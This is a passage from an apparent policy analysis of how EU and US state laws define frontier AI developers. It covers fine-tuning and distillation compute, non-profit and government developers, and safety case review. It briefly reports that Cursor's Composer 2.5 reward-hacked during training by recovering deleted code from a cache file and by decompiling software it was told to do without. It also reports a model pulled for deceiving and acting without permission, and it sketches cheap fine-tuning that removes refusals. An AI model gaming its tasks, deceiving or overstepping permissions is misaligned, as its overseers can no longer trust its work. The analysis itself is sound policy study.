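If these shares are right, Cursor comfortably meets the EU's one-third criterion. Its training for Composer 2 took about three times as much compute as the base model, which is nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, it took about 5.7 times as much as the base, a ratio of 85 to 15. Even if only an eighth of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 went on updating weights and the rest on generating attempts, the part that undoubtedly counts would be 37.5% of the base model's compute. Control over the weights also supports counting Cursor as a developer. It updated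 them itself and sent them to another company, Fireworks AI, which ran the model during reinforcement learning.

Cursor's best argument against being a provider would be that Composer is not a general-purpose model. Cursor describes Composer 2 as a specialised model for software engineering, and the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well. But the Commission's examples are tasks such as transcribing speech, and software engineering is much broader. Composer 2 can also answer questions and write plans, and it probably keeps a lot of Kimi's general knowledge. The argument might be stronger in California, where a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output".

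It is harder to say whether Composer reaches either compute threshold, because Cursor has published shares of compute but not totals. Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot made K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters, and Digital Applied (2026), a marketing consultancy's website, gives its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5 Review* (2026) describes a chart in which Cursor attributed 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, another 7.5% to the further training that produced K2.5, and 85% to its own work. These figures imply rough totals of 6 × 10^24 FLOP for K2.5, including Kimi K2, 2.4 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 4 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5.

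Neither website is a strong source, and "compute" in Cursor's statements could mean operations, chip time or money. The difference matters because Cursor did some of its training in compact number formats, which let a chip perform several times as many operations an hour. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. The true totals could therefore be much higher than these estimates, though Composer 2.5's total would have to be two and a half times its estimate to reach California's threshold.

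If the estimates are roughly right, both Composer models are above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although their base model was not. Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer reuses weights, the compute used to train them counts towards the new model's total. Cursor's own training would have been enough to put both models over the threshold without it. Both are below California's threshold, even with the base model's compute included, so the disputed clause does not affect them.

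| Builder | Own training as a share of the base | EU one-third criterion | California, base included | California, own training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company | 0.003% | Not met | Above the threshold | Below |
| Legal-software firm | 40% | Met | Below | Below |
| Medical-software firm | 22% | Not met | Above the threshold | Below |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | About 300% | Met | Probably below | Probably below |
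| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Met | Probably below | Probably below |

Curl was right that Cursor could offer a highly capable coding model without becoming a frontier developer in California, but that is because the threshold is high, not because of how the clause is read. Cursor also didn't stay in that position for long. It announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. The new model is being trained from scratch, so there is no question of whether to count an earlier model's compute. By the estimate above, its training would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times California's threshold.

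In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company and that the new model was meant for more than coding. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 a month later. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026), Cursor said it had helped train the model and called it "the first we've built for more than software engineering". Grok 4.5 may well be the model that Cursor announced in May. If so, the remaining question is which of two companies under the same owner is the developer.

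Composer 2.5 also illustrates why the heavy modifier, not the original developer, is in a position to argue that a system is safe. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat at some of its exercises. In one exercise, Cursor had deleted part of a program and asked the model to write it again. The model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled code to reconstruct software it was supposed to do without. Cursor found these tricks by monitoring the training with AI tools. Moonshot could not have found them by testing Kimi K2.5, because they arose in training that Cursor designed and ran.

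### Distillation

Neither the European nor the Californian way of counting compute works well for distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer of a distilled model must count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, unless those outputs are publicly available, but need not count the compute used to train the teacher.

Suppose the teacher is the model with 600 billion active parameters that took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating a trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^23. The student's total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.4% of the teacher's training compute and well below both thresholds.

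The total can rise a lot if the developer keeps only some of the outputs, because the European Commission's guidelines also count the computing used to generate the discarded ones. If the developer generates ten trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion, the total rises to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, even though the student model is trained on no more data than before. A developer that bought the outputs through another company's API might not know how much computing they took.

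Curl worries that a company could get around California's law by training a large teacher model and releasing only a small student with similar abilities. A company that trains a teacher above the compute threshold is still a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. But the student would not be a frontier model, so the company could release it without the report that the law requires for a new frontier model. Curl therefore suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's.

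New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by distilling another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute to do so. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed in the earlier example, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could cover models trained with less than a twentieth of the compute that the law otherwise required. It would not have covered the student model trained with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have cost about $2 million.

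The clause covered less than it seemed to, because the act applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. It would have covered a big laboratory's distilled version of its own flagship model, the case that worries Curl, but not an outsider that spent $20 million on copying another developer's model. New York removed the clause in March 2026, when it amended the act to match California's definitions. Both states now judge a distilled model by the operations used to train it.

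Adding the teacher's compute, as Curl suggests, would close the gap but create other problems. A company that used a frontier model to write a small part of its training data would have to add all of that model's compute, even if the student learned very little from it. AI-written text is also common on the web, so almost every new model learns something from earlier ones by accident. The Commission leaves out publicly available synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public data.

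New York's separate, lower threshold for distilled models was more promising. It did not count the teacher's training cost toward the student's, and its spending minimum exempted small experiments. If the legislature had also lowered the spending minimum for developers, the threshold could have covered companies that distill another developer's model. The legislature would still have needed to define how much of a student's training must come from a teacher for the student to count as distilled.

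### Cheap changes that raise the risk

A modifier who does little training can often make a large difference to risk, but all these rules assume otherwise. Suppose 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each are enough to make the travel company's base model stop refusing dangerous requests. The training would take 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 25 hours of chip time, and cost around $50. It would be a million times too small to meet the one-third criterion. If the model already contained the knowledge to help with a biological weapon, this training might affect public safety more than all of Cursor's reinforcement learning.

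The Commission's underlying test can cover this case in principle, because a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But the guidelines give no indicator for risk itself, so a firm that has used little compute has no obvious reason to think it might be a provider. California's law covers such a modifier only if its clause is read broadly, and that reading also covers the hobbyist and the travel company. Requiring a minimum contribution would exclude all three.

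One reply is that the original developer should take responsibility for changes that take little compute, since they are easy to foresee. Anyone who publishes weights should expect someone to train the refusals away, and should release the model only if it would be safe enough without them. This fits the Commission's reasoning about those who modify a model heavily, whose effects the original provider cannot foresee. It also covers people who remove safeguards maliciously and would never write a safety case.

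The reply works less well for companies with a legitimate purpose. A drug company might train a model to answer chemistry questions it used to refuse, and a security firm might train one to break into its clients' networks. Each company knows what it changed, who will use the model and how it will control access, while the original developer knows none of this. A test based only on compute would not cover either company.

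A test based on risk would need a baseline, so the original developer would have to share the results of its tests for dangerous abilities, with and without the refusals. The modifier would then run the same tests on its own version. Someone would also have to decide how big a difference counts as significant. If a model refused 99% of dangerous requests before the change and 97% afterwards, the extra risk might be slight. If the rate fell to 40%, the extra risk would clearly be more than slight, unless the modifier had added its own safeguards.

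Something must also trigger the tests, or modifiers would have an incentive not to run them. Arnold and Bernardo's first filter, compute, could be that trigger. For modifications that use little compute, the filter would have to count the compute of the whole model, because the modifier's own share would almost never be large enough. Everyone who fine-tuned a very large open-weight model would then have to run at least a short test. Most could afford an automated test of 1,000 dangerous requests, and only those whose models did badly would need to do more.

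Even this would miss changes that involve no training. A firm can raise the risk without changing the weights if it removes a filter or gives a model tools that its developer had withheld. Mythos 5.1, for example, can do things that Fable 5.1 blocks. If risk alone made a firm a frontier AI developer, the term would cover many product builders that have trained nothing, and "design and train" would no longer mean much. Lawmakers could instead require such firms to test and report their changes, and reserve the term for organisations that did a large part of the training themselves.

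## Non-profit, academic and governmental developers

Companies train nearly all of today's frontier systems, but the 2024 definition does not depend on who owns an organisation or what happens to its profits. A charity, university or ministry could therefore qualify, although Buhl and colleagues say only that this could happen "in theory".

OpenAI was arguably a frontier developer while it was still a non-profit. It announced GPT-2, one of the strongest language models of its day, in February 2019. The next month it set up a company that could accept investors' money, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. Cost is still the main reason non-profits and public bodies don't develop frontier models. American states differ on whether their laws would cover one that did.

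### How far behind the public models are

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released them in September 2025. Both teams disclose the size of their models and training data, so anyone can estimate the training compute with the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. For the larger Apertus model, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

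Falcon 180B and Metabrain are both state-backed models from the Gulf. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, developed Falcon 180B. Aramco, Saudi Arabia's largely state-owned oil company, developed Metabrain.

| Model | Organisation | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Ai2 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
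| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Apertus (2025) | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Metabrain (2024) | Aramco | 250 billion | 7 trillion | 1.05 × 10^25 | 105% |

Apertus is close to the EU's threshold. If the Swiss team had trained the same network on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the model would have been presumed to have systemic risk under EU law. But the leading companies were already using far more training compute by then. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, which came out seven months before Apertus, used about 73 times as much. None of the four models reaches an eighth of California's threshold, and none was among the best in the world when it appeared.

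The Swiss universities had one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, Alps, which has 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would take the whole machine almost nine months. Physicists, climate scientists and many others who also use Alps would have to stop using it during the run. Renting chips would be quicker, but at $2 per chip-hour the run would cost about $139 million. That is nearly all of the $152 million that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together awarded Ai2 in August 2025 to build open models for science.

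A non-profit can get closer to the frontier by building on another developer's model. In January 2025, Ai2 released Tülu 3 405B, which it made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the original, so Ai2's version exceeds the EU's training compute threshold. But Ai2 contributed far less of that compute than the one third at which the European Commission would normally treat a modifier as a provider.

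No non-profit institute or university currently seems to be a frontier AI developer. More efficient training could let one build a model with frontier capabilities without reaching a compute threshold. A definition based on comparing capabilities would then include that developer, but California's law would not.

### Non-profits that control companies

OpenAI still has a non-profit at its head. Under a restructuring completed in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, which trains the models and sells the products. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

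Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity owns it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent.

In both cases, the developer is the company, since its staff design and train the systems. The OpenAI Foundation is not a frontier AI developer, and neither is the retail group whose subsidiary trained a model. A public purpose does not make a company's models safer, though it may affect which risks the directors will accept.

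These arrangements matter more for who decides what to do with a safety case. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and it can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. If OpenAI Group wrote a safety case, a committee of the non-profit could therefore reject it. This separates the writer from the decision-maker, but only to a limited extent, because most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

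### A laboratory that lives on donations

Suppose a laboratory funded by philanthropists trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and gives the model away. In California, the laboratory is a frontier developer, since the law has no exemption for non-profits. Whether it is a *large* frontier developer depends on whether donations count as "gross revenues", which the law does not define. A regulator would have a good argument for counting them, because American non-profits list contributions as revenue in their accounts and tax returns, although in ordinary speech revenue often means sales, and the laboratory has none.

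If donations count as revenue, their timing can matter more than their size. A donor might promise the laboratory $2.5 billion in December 2026, to be spent over five years. Under American accounting rules, a non-profit generally records an unconditional promise as revenue when the donor makes it. The laboratory would therefore be a large frontier developer in 2027 because of its 2026 revenue. Unless it raised more money, it would drop to the lower tier in 2028, even though it would still be spending $500 million a year and might not have a model to release until then.

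If donations count as revenue, a start-up that raised $2.5 billion from investors would be treated more leniently than a charity with the same budget, staff and model, because selling shares does not produce revenue. Only the charity would have to publish a safety framework. It would be perverse if giving up the chance of profit brought heavier duties. If donations do not count, the charity could spend any amount and stay in the lower tier permanently, which is hardly better.

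Research spending is a fairer measure here, because a dollar counts the same whether it comes from a donor, an investor or a customer. It would have to include the value of donated computing. For example, a cloud company's gift of 100 million chip-hours to a laboratory would be worth $200 million at $2 an hour.

The affiliate rule can also put a charity in the upper tier if its founder controls both the charity and a company with large sales. A donor who gives large sums but has no say in how the charity is run does not control it.

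### Universities and research

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's amended law still differs from California's in a few respects. One is an exemption for academic work. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State to the extent that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

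The exemption covers only academic research by colleges. If researchers at Cornell trained a model above the threshold and wrote a paper about it, they would have no obligations under the law. If Cornell sold access to the same model, that would be hard to call academic research. Publishing the weights falls somewhere in between, because scientists routinely share their materials, but nobody can undo the release. Ai2 would not be exempt even for academic research, because it is not a college.

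The Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not be exempt from New York's RAISE Act, because the exemption for accredited universities applies only to those in New York. The act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A frontier model from MIT could therefore be covered once people in New York used it, while an identical model from Cornell would be exempt.

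The act also has a gap when a university sells a model. Suppose Cornell trains a frontier model for research and then sells all rights to it to a start-up, which puts the model on the market unchanged. Neither appears to have a frontier developer's duties, because Cornell's work was exempt and the start-up has not trained anything. The version of the act that legislators passed in June 2025 transferred the duties to whoever acquired the full rights to a model, but the definitions now in the statute contain no such rule.

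New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of universities and research institutions in the state that share a publicly funded supercomputer. This exemption has no "to the extent" condition, so on a literal reading the consortium could train and sell a frontier model without any duties under the act, though the state did not set it up for that purpose.

By contrast, the engrossed text of Illinois's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), has no exemption for universities. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the engrossed text, giving a third party access to a model mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" it does not count as deployment. California and New York have the same clause without the word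 "researching". A university in Illinois could therefore share a frontier model with scientists elsewhere without first publishing a transparency report, but it would still have to report serious incidents.

California has no academic exemption. Stanford would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, and it would be in the upper tier because its income is far above $500 million. The University of California has revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it from hospitals. As in the supermarket example, revenue unrelated to AI counts towards the threshold. This is less troubling than the donor's case, since a university that can find over $100 million for a training run can also afford to assess the risks.

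The EU's AI Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and models that serve only scientific research and development. A university can therefore train a very large model in its laboratory without becoming a provider. Once it puts the weights on a public website, the first exemption no longer applies, because the European Commission lists downloads among the ways to place a model on the market.

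The supply must also take place "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it is free of charge, and this condition might help the university. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, a non-profit can act commercially, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies the product and what it intends. An occasional release by a few doctoral students would probably not count as commercial. Apertus is a harder case, because the Swiss universities give it away but want businesses to build on it, and the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to its customers.

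If ETH Zurich and EPFL are providers, their duties are light. Apertus was trained with 63 times the 10^23 FLOP at which a language model normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission's first draft set this threshold at 10^22, but the examples below 10^23 included several research models from academic groups and non-profits, and the Commission decided that the Act should not cover models of that kind. Because Apertus has open weights and is below the systemic-risk threshold, its makers can avoid writing technical documentation for regulators and for firms that use the model. They would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If they had trained Apertus on 24 trillion tokens, it would have crossed the systemic-risk threshold, and they would have lost the open-source exemption and taken on the additional duties for models with systemic risk.

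### What a state does when it "builds" AI

When politicians announce that their country is building its own AI, the state may be training a system itself, paying an institute to train one, providing the computers, or hiring a company. It is the developer in only some of these cases.

A government department designs and trains a system if its own staff choose the architecture, prepare the data and run the training. No department is publicly known to have made a frontier system this way. An intelligence agency could in principle have done so in secret, but training one takes tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many scarce specialists, all of which are hard to hide.

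Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) through its Advanced Technology Research Council. TII's researchers designed Falcon 180B and trained it on computers rented from Amazon, so TII is the developer, the government is its funder and Amazon is its supplier. If the Council told TII which data to use and when to release a model, it would have some of a developer's influence, and TII would need the Council's cooperation to write a safety case, as any subsidiary would need its parent's.

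California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, if the legislature funds it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a consortium of 14 people from universities, national laboratories, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field must deliver a plan by 1 January 2027. CalCompute would probably belong to the University of California and would let researchers use its machines. Its role would be like a cloud company's, so researchers who trained a model there would be the developers, unless the cluster's own experts began to choose the training methods.

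President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, which scientists would use to train foundation models for research. When the department's laboratories train such a model, they are its developers. A model that only predicts how materials behave would not be a frontier AI system, because it is not general-purpose, but one that could read papers, write code and plan experiments might be.

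The department will have enough computing power for this. In October 2025 it announced a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the machine could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, less than a twentieth of the time Alps would need.

A government that hires an AI company may be buying anything from access to an existing model to the development of a new one. In June 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it awarded contracts of the same size to Anthropic, Google and xAI. A department that gets access to an existing model, or to a version with some extra training, is a customer. It would be the developer if it specified a new model, approved the design, supplied secret data and took possession of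 the weights, provided that training done on a client's behalf counts as the client's own. The contractor would still know the most about the training, so the contract should require it to hand over its records and test results along with the weights.

### A joint laboratory or a national project

Several European researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 countries fund together. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the same comparison in February 2025 when she announced a very different plan, a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories". These would be large computing centres where companies and scientists could train their own models, so the centres themselves would not be developers.

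CERN has its own staff, budget and director, and it designs and runs its accelerators. An AI laboratory on that model would employ the researchers and train the systems itself, so it would be a frontier AI developer if the systems were capable enough. The member states would be funders. Responsibility would be clearer than in a loose consortium, where a dozen national institutes might each contribute part of a model and none could answer for the whole.

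An international organisation usually has immunity from national courts. The EU's definition of a provider includes any "other body", which is broad enough to cover a joint laboratory, but a regulator could not easily fine a laboratory that had immunity. The founding treaty would have to specify who oversees safety. In 2010 CERN signed an agreement with the French and Swiss governments under which their nuclear safety and radiation authorities jointly examine the safety of its installations, since its accelerators cross the border.

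In the United States, the debate has been about a national project. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The commission's main proposal was to give the government authority to sign long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

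The Army directed the Manhattan Project through a network of contractors. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford. A government that ran an AI project this way, deciding what to build and combining the work of several firms, would be the developer even if it employed few of the engineers. If it only gave each firm money and electricity to pursue its own plans, the firms would remain the developers.

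### Whether a government is a "person"

All three state laws define a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model, and in law a government can be a person. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) excludes governments with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses almost the same list.

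Oddly, this means the University of Chicago would be a frontier developer if it trained a large enough model, because it is private. The University of Illinois probably would not be, even if it used the same computers and methods, because it is a public body.

California's law does not define "person", as the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows. A court would probably start with the rule in *Wells v. One2One Learning*, a 2006 California Supreme Court case about whether school districts could be sued for making false claims on public money. Under that rule, a "person" in a California statute includes state and local government bodies, unless there are signs that the legislature meant otherwise or the law would interfere with their sovereign powers.

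The school districts won because the false-claims law's definition of "person" seemed to leave governments out, and because its penalties, usually three times the damage plus up to $10,000 for each claim, could have crippled a district's schools. Neither reason applies well to SB 53. It does not define "person", and a penalty of up to $1 million would not stop the University of California from teaching. However, the legislature's findings are mostly about companies and industry. SB 53 probably covers Californian public universities and agencies, but nobody has tested this.

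In the same case, the court held that non-profit corporations running charter schools *were* persons, although state law treated their schools as part of the public system. A non-profit company that a government set up to train models could likewise expect to count as a person in California.

The US Constitution bars states from regulating federal operations without Congress's consent, so states cannot easily apply their AI laws to the federal government. It is less clear whether they could apply them to a contractor that runs a federal laboratory. The Department of Energy owns Argonne, for example, but a limited liability company belonging to the University of Chicago runs it under contract. Illinois's list of persons includes limited liability companies, so if Argonne trained a frontier model, the contractor could fit the state's definition of a frontier developer. It could still argue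 that it was doing federal work, which the state may not regulate.

| Organisation that trains a model above 10^26 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit institute | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Private university in the state | Covered | Exempt for academic research | Covered |
| Public university in the state | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
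| Agency of the state | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Federal agency | State cannot enforce | Not covered | Not covered |

This question does not arise in the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also notes. The Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. This exclusion covers a targeting system built by a private arms company, but not a general assistant that a defence ministry offers to the public. If a ministry lent its secret model to the tax office, the exclusion would no longer cover that use, because the model's purpose would not be exclusively military.

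### Should public bodies be exempt?

One argument for an exemption is that public bodies serve the public. Arnold and Bernardo say lawmakers might consider exempting governments that provide a valuable service at little or no cost, particularly if they are already slow to adopt useful technology, though they add that such groups should not always be exempt. Their reasoning suits a city that wants a chatbot to answer questions about rubbish collection, but it has much less force for a government that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a frontier system, because that government is not slow to adopt technology.

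Secrecy is a more serious concern. A safety case for a military system might describe what the system can do, where it fails and how to get past its safeguards, all of which would be useful to an enemy. But that is a reason to restrict who reads the safety case, as governments have long done with secret documents. Companies already face a milder form of the problem. California lets them remove passages from published documents to protect national security if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois lets a developer require its auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes.

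Defenders of an exemption can also appeal to sovereignty. A government answers to voters and a legislature, and it may have to accept risks, in a war for example, that no company should accept on its own. A regulator that could veto a defence system would be making a decision that belongs to ministers. This is a good argument for giving ministers the final decision, but they can still make it after reading a safety case and the reviewers' objections, and doing so would probably improve it.

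The argument against an exemption is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, or can escape its operators' control, is as dangerous in a ministry as in a company. Arnold and Bernardo's reason for regulating models rather than companies applies to governments too. A government laboratory may be better guarded than a start-up, but it can document that in its safety case. It may also be a more attractive target for foreign spies.

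Government ownership can add a risk. Buhl and colleagues count serious disruption of the social and political order among the catastrophes that a safety case should address. A government with a system far better than anyone else's could use it to watch its critics or hold on to power. A company's safety case would treat this as misuse by a customer, but in a government's safety case the possible misuser is the owner. This is awkward for the government's own officials to write about and is a strong reason to have outsiders read the safety case.

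California, New York and Illinois all exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company that sells to the government can therefore leave out of its risk assessment the possibility that the armed forces will lawfully use its model in a destructive cyberattack, though its other duties still apply. This leaves the government to assess that risk, and none of the three states can require it to do so.

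### Who reviews a government's safety case

Governments have written safety cases for their own dangerous equipment for decades. Buhl and colleagues take their definition of a safety case from a 2007 British Ministry of Defence standard for ships, aircraft and weapons. It has always been difficult to find a reviewer who has access to the secret information and is independent enough to object.

The US Department of Energy owns nuclear weapons plants and research reactors, and the commission that licenses civilian power stations has no authority over most of them. Companies or universities run these sites as contractors. A federal regulation requires the contractor to analyse everything that could go wrong at a nuclear facility, decide what controls are necessary, and submit the analysis to the department. Officials write their own evaluation and approve or reject the analysis. The contractor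 must update the analysis every year and get approval before making a change that it does not cover.

In this arrangement, the writer and the reviewer belong to different organisations, but the reviewer also owns the plant and wants its products. Congress added an outside check in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect the sites and read classified documents. The board sends recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, who must publicly explain any rejection, but it cannot close a plant or fine anyone.

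For years, federal law exempted several of the Department of Energy's non-profit contractors from fines for breaking nuclear safety rules. In 2005 Congress ended that exemption for new contracts and capped a non-profit contractor's fines in any year at the fees it earned that year. A similar cap would suit a charity that trained frontier systems, because it would keep the charity's legal duties in place without exposing it to a fine that could close the laboratory.

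A government's review can fail, as Britain's did before a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a year or two earlier, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

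Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left many hazards unresolved, that the ministry's team had not checked the work properly, and that QinetiQ had approved it without doing what an independent adviser should. Everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Despite a formal review, none of the three organisations had seriously tried to prove the safety case wrong. A government that believed its AI laboratory was especially responsible could easily make the same mistake.

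The ministry responded in 2010 by setting up the Military Aviation Authority, which now belongs to the Defence Safety Authority. The authority is part of the ministry, so it can see secret material, but is independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Named senior officers are personally accountable for the risks to life in the activities they command, which makes it harder for a committee to approve something that no individual would defend.

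A government's own AI system would need at least this much separation. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could review a Ministry of Defence system, because the institute belongs to a different department and already tests frontier models. In the United States, a Department of Commerce centre that does similar work could review a Department of Energy model. Both reviewers would still answer to the same government as the developer. Illinois bars an auditor and a large developer from having a financial interest in each other, and a reviewer whose budget and career depend on the same ministers as the developer would struggle to meet the spirit of that rule.

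A legislature can provide some of the independence that is missing when a government oversees its own AI systems. It could set up a small board on the American nuclear model, with security clearance and members whom the executive cannot dismiss at will. The board could read the full safety case and publish its conclusions without the secret details. It would not need the power to stop a system, because ministers would have to be fairly sure of their case if they had to tell the public they were overruling the board and give their reasons to a committee that could see the evidence.

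## Why the developer is asked for the safety case

A regulator, an independent laboratory or the firms that build products on a frontier AI system could each, in principle, write its safety case. Buhl and colleagues give the job to the developer. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The developer has the weights, the training records and the results of tests on unreleased versions, which nobody else has in full.
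2. The developer decides whether to train the system and whether to release it.
3. Some risks arise before there is any product, including risks from the developer's own use of the system.
4. One safety case from the developer can serve every product built on the system.

All four are largely true, but each has exceptions that leave part of the argument to other organisations.

### What the developer knows

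Developers know more about their systems than regulators do, and they know it sooner. A law can make developers share documents, but Buhl and colleagues point out that some of what a developer's staff know is hard to pass on. For example, an engineer may remember that a training run went wrong and was restarted from an earlier copy of the weights, without realising that an outsider would want to know.

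In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fault that no customer could have discovered. Its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models over about 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

The main alternative to a safety case is for a regulator to write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Rules are usually public, cheaper to follow and easier to enforce consistently. But the regulator then has to work out which practices are adequate, with less expertise than the companies it regulates, and its rules may soon be out of date. Buhl and colleagues conclude that safety cases suit frontier systems better. They suggest regulators could later turn the best practices into rules for systems that are no longer at the frontier. Feakins and colleagues object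 to a similar proposal for turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit one system in one setting. A rule could still set a minimum, such as a compulsory test for help with nerve agents, as long as a developer that passed the test still had to make the rest of the argument.

California's SB 53 is based on similar reasoning about expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical knowledge, while government bodies check their claims.

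The developer knows much less about how customers will use the system. It may not know that a hospital relies on the model to check drug doses, or that the staff who read the answers are at the end of a 12-hour shift. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can assess every possible use of a general-purpose system one by one.

How much the developer needs to know about the customer depends on the harm. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can do so through almost any product that sends it the user's question, so the developer can assess that danger without knowing the customer. The danger of a wrong drug dose, however, depends almost entirely on who reads the answer and what they do next. Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to catastrophic risks, where the developer's knowledge matters most.

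### Who can act on the answer

In many British industries, the law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop adding safety measures only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. To show that it has reached that point, the company has to explain why it rejected safer alternatives. For a frontier AI system, only the developer could have chosen alternatives such as leaving some biology papers out of the training data, training longer against deception, or not releasing the system.

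A product firm that finds a fault in a model can add a filter or change supplier, but it usually cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain it or hold it back. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to newspaper reports quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

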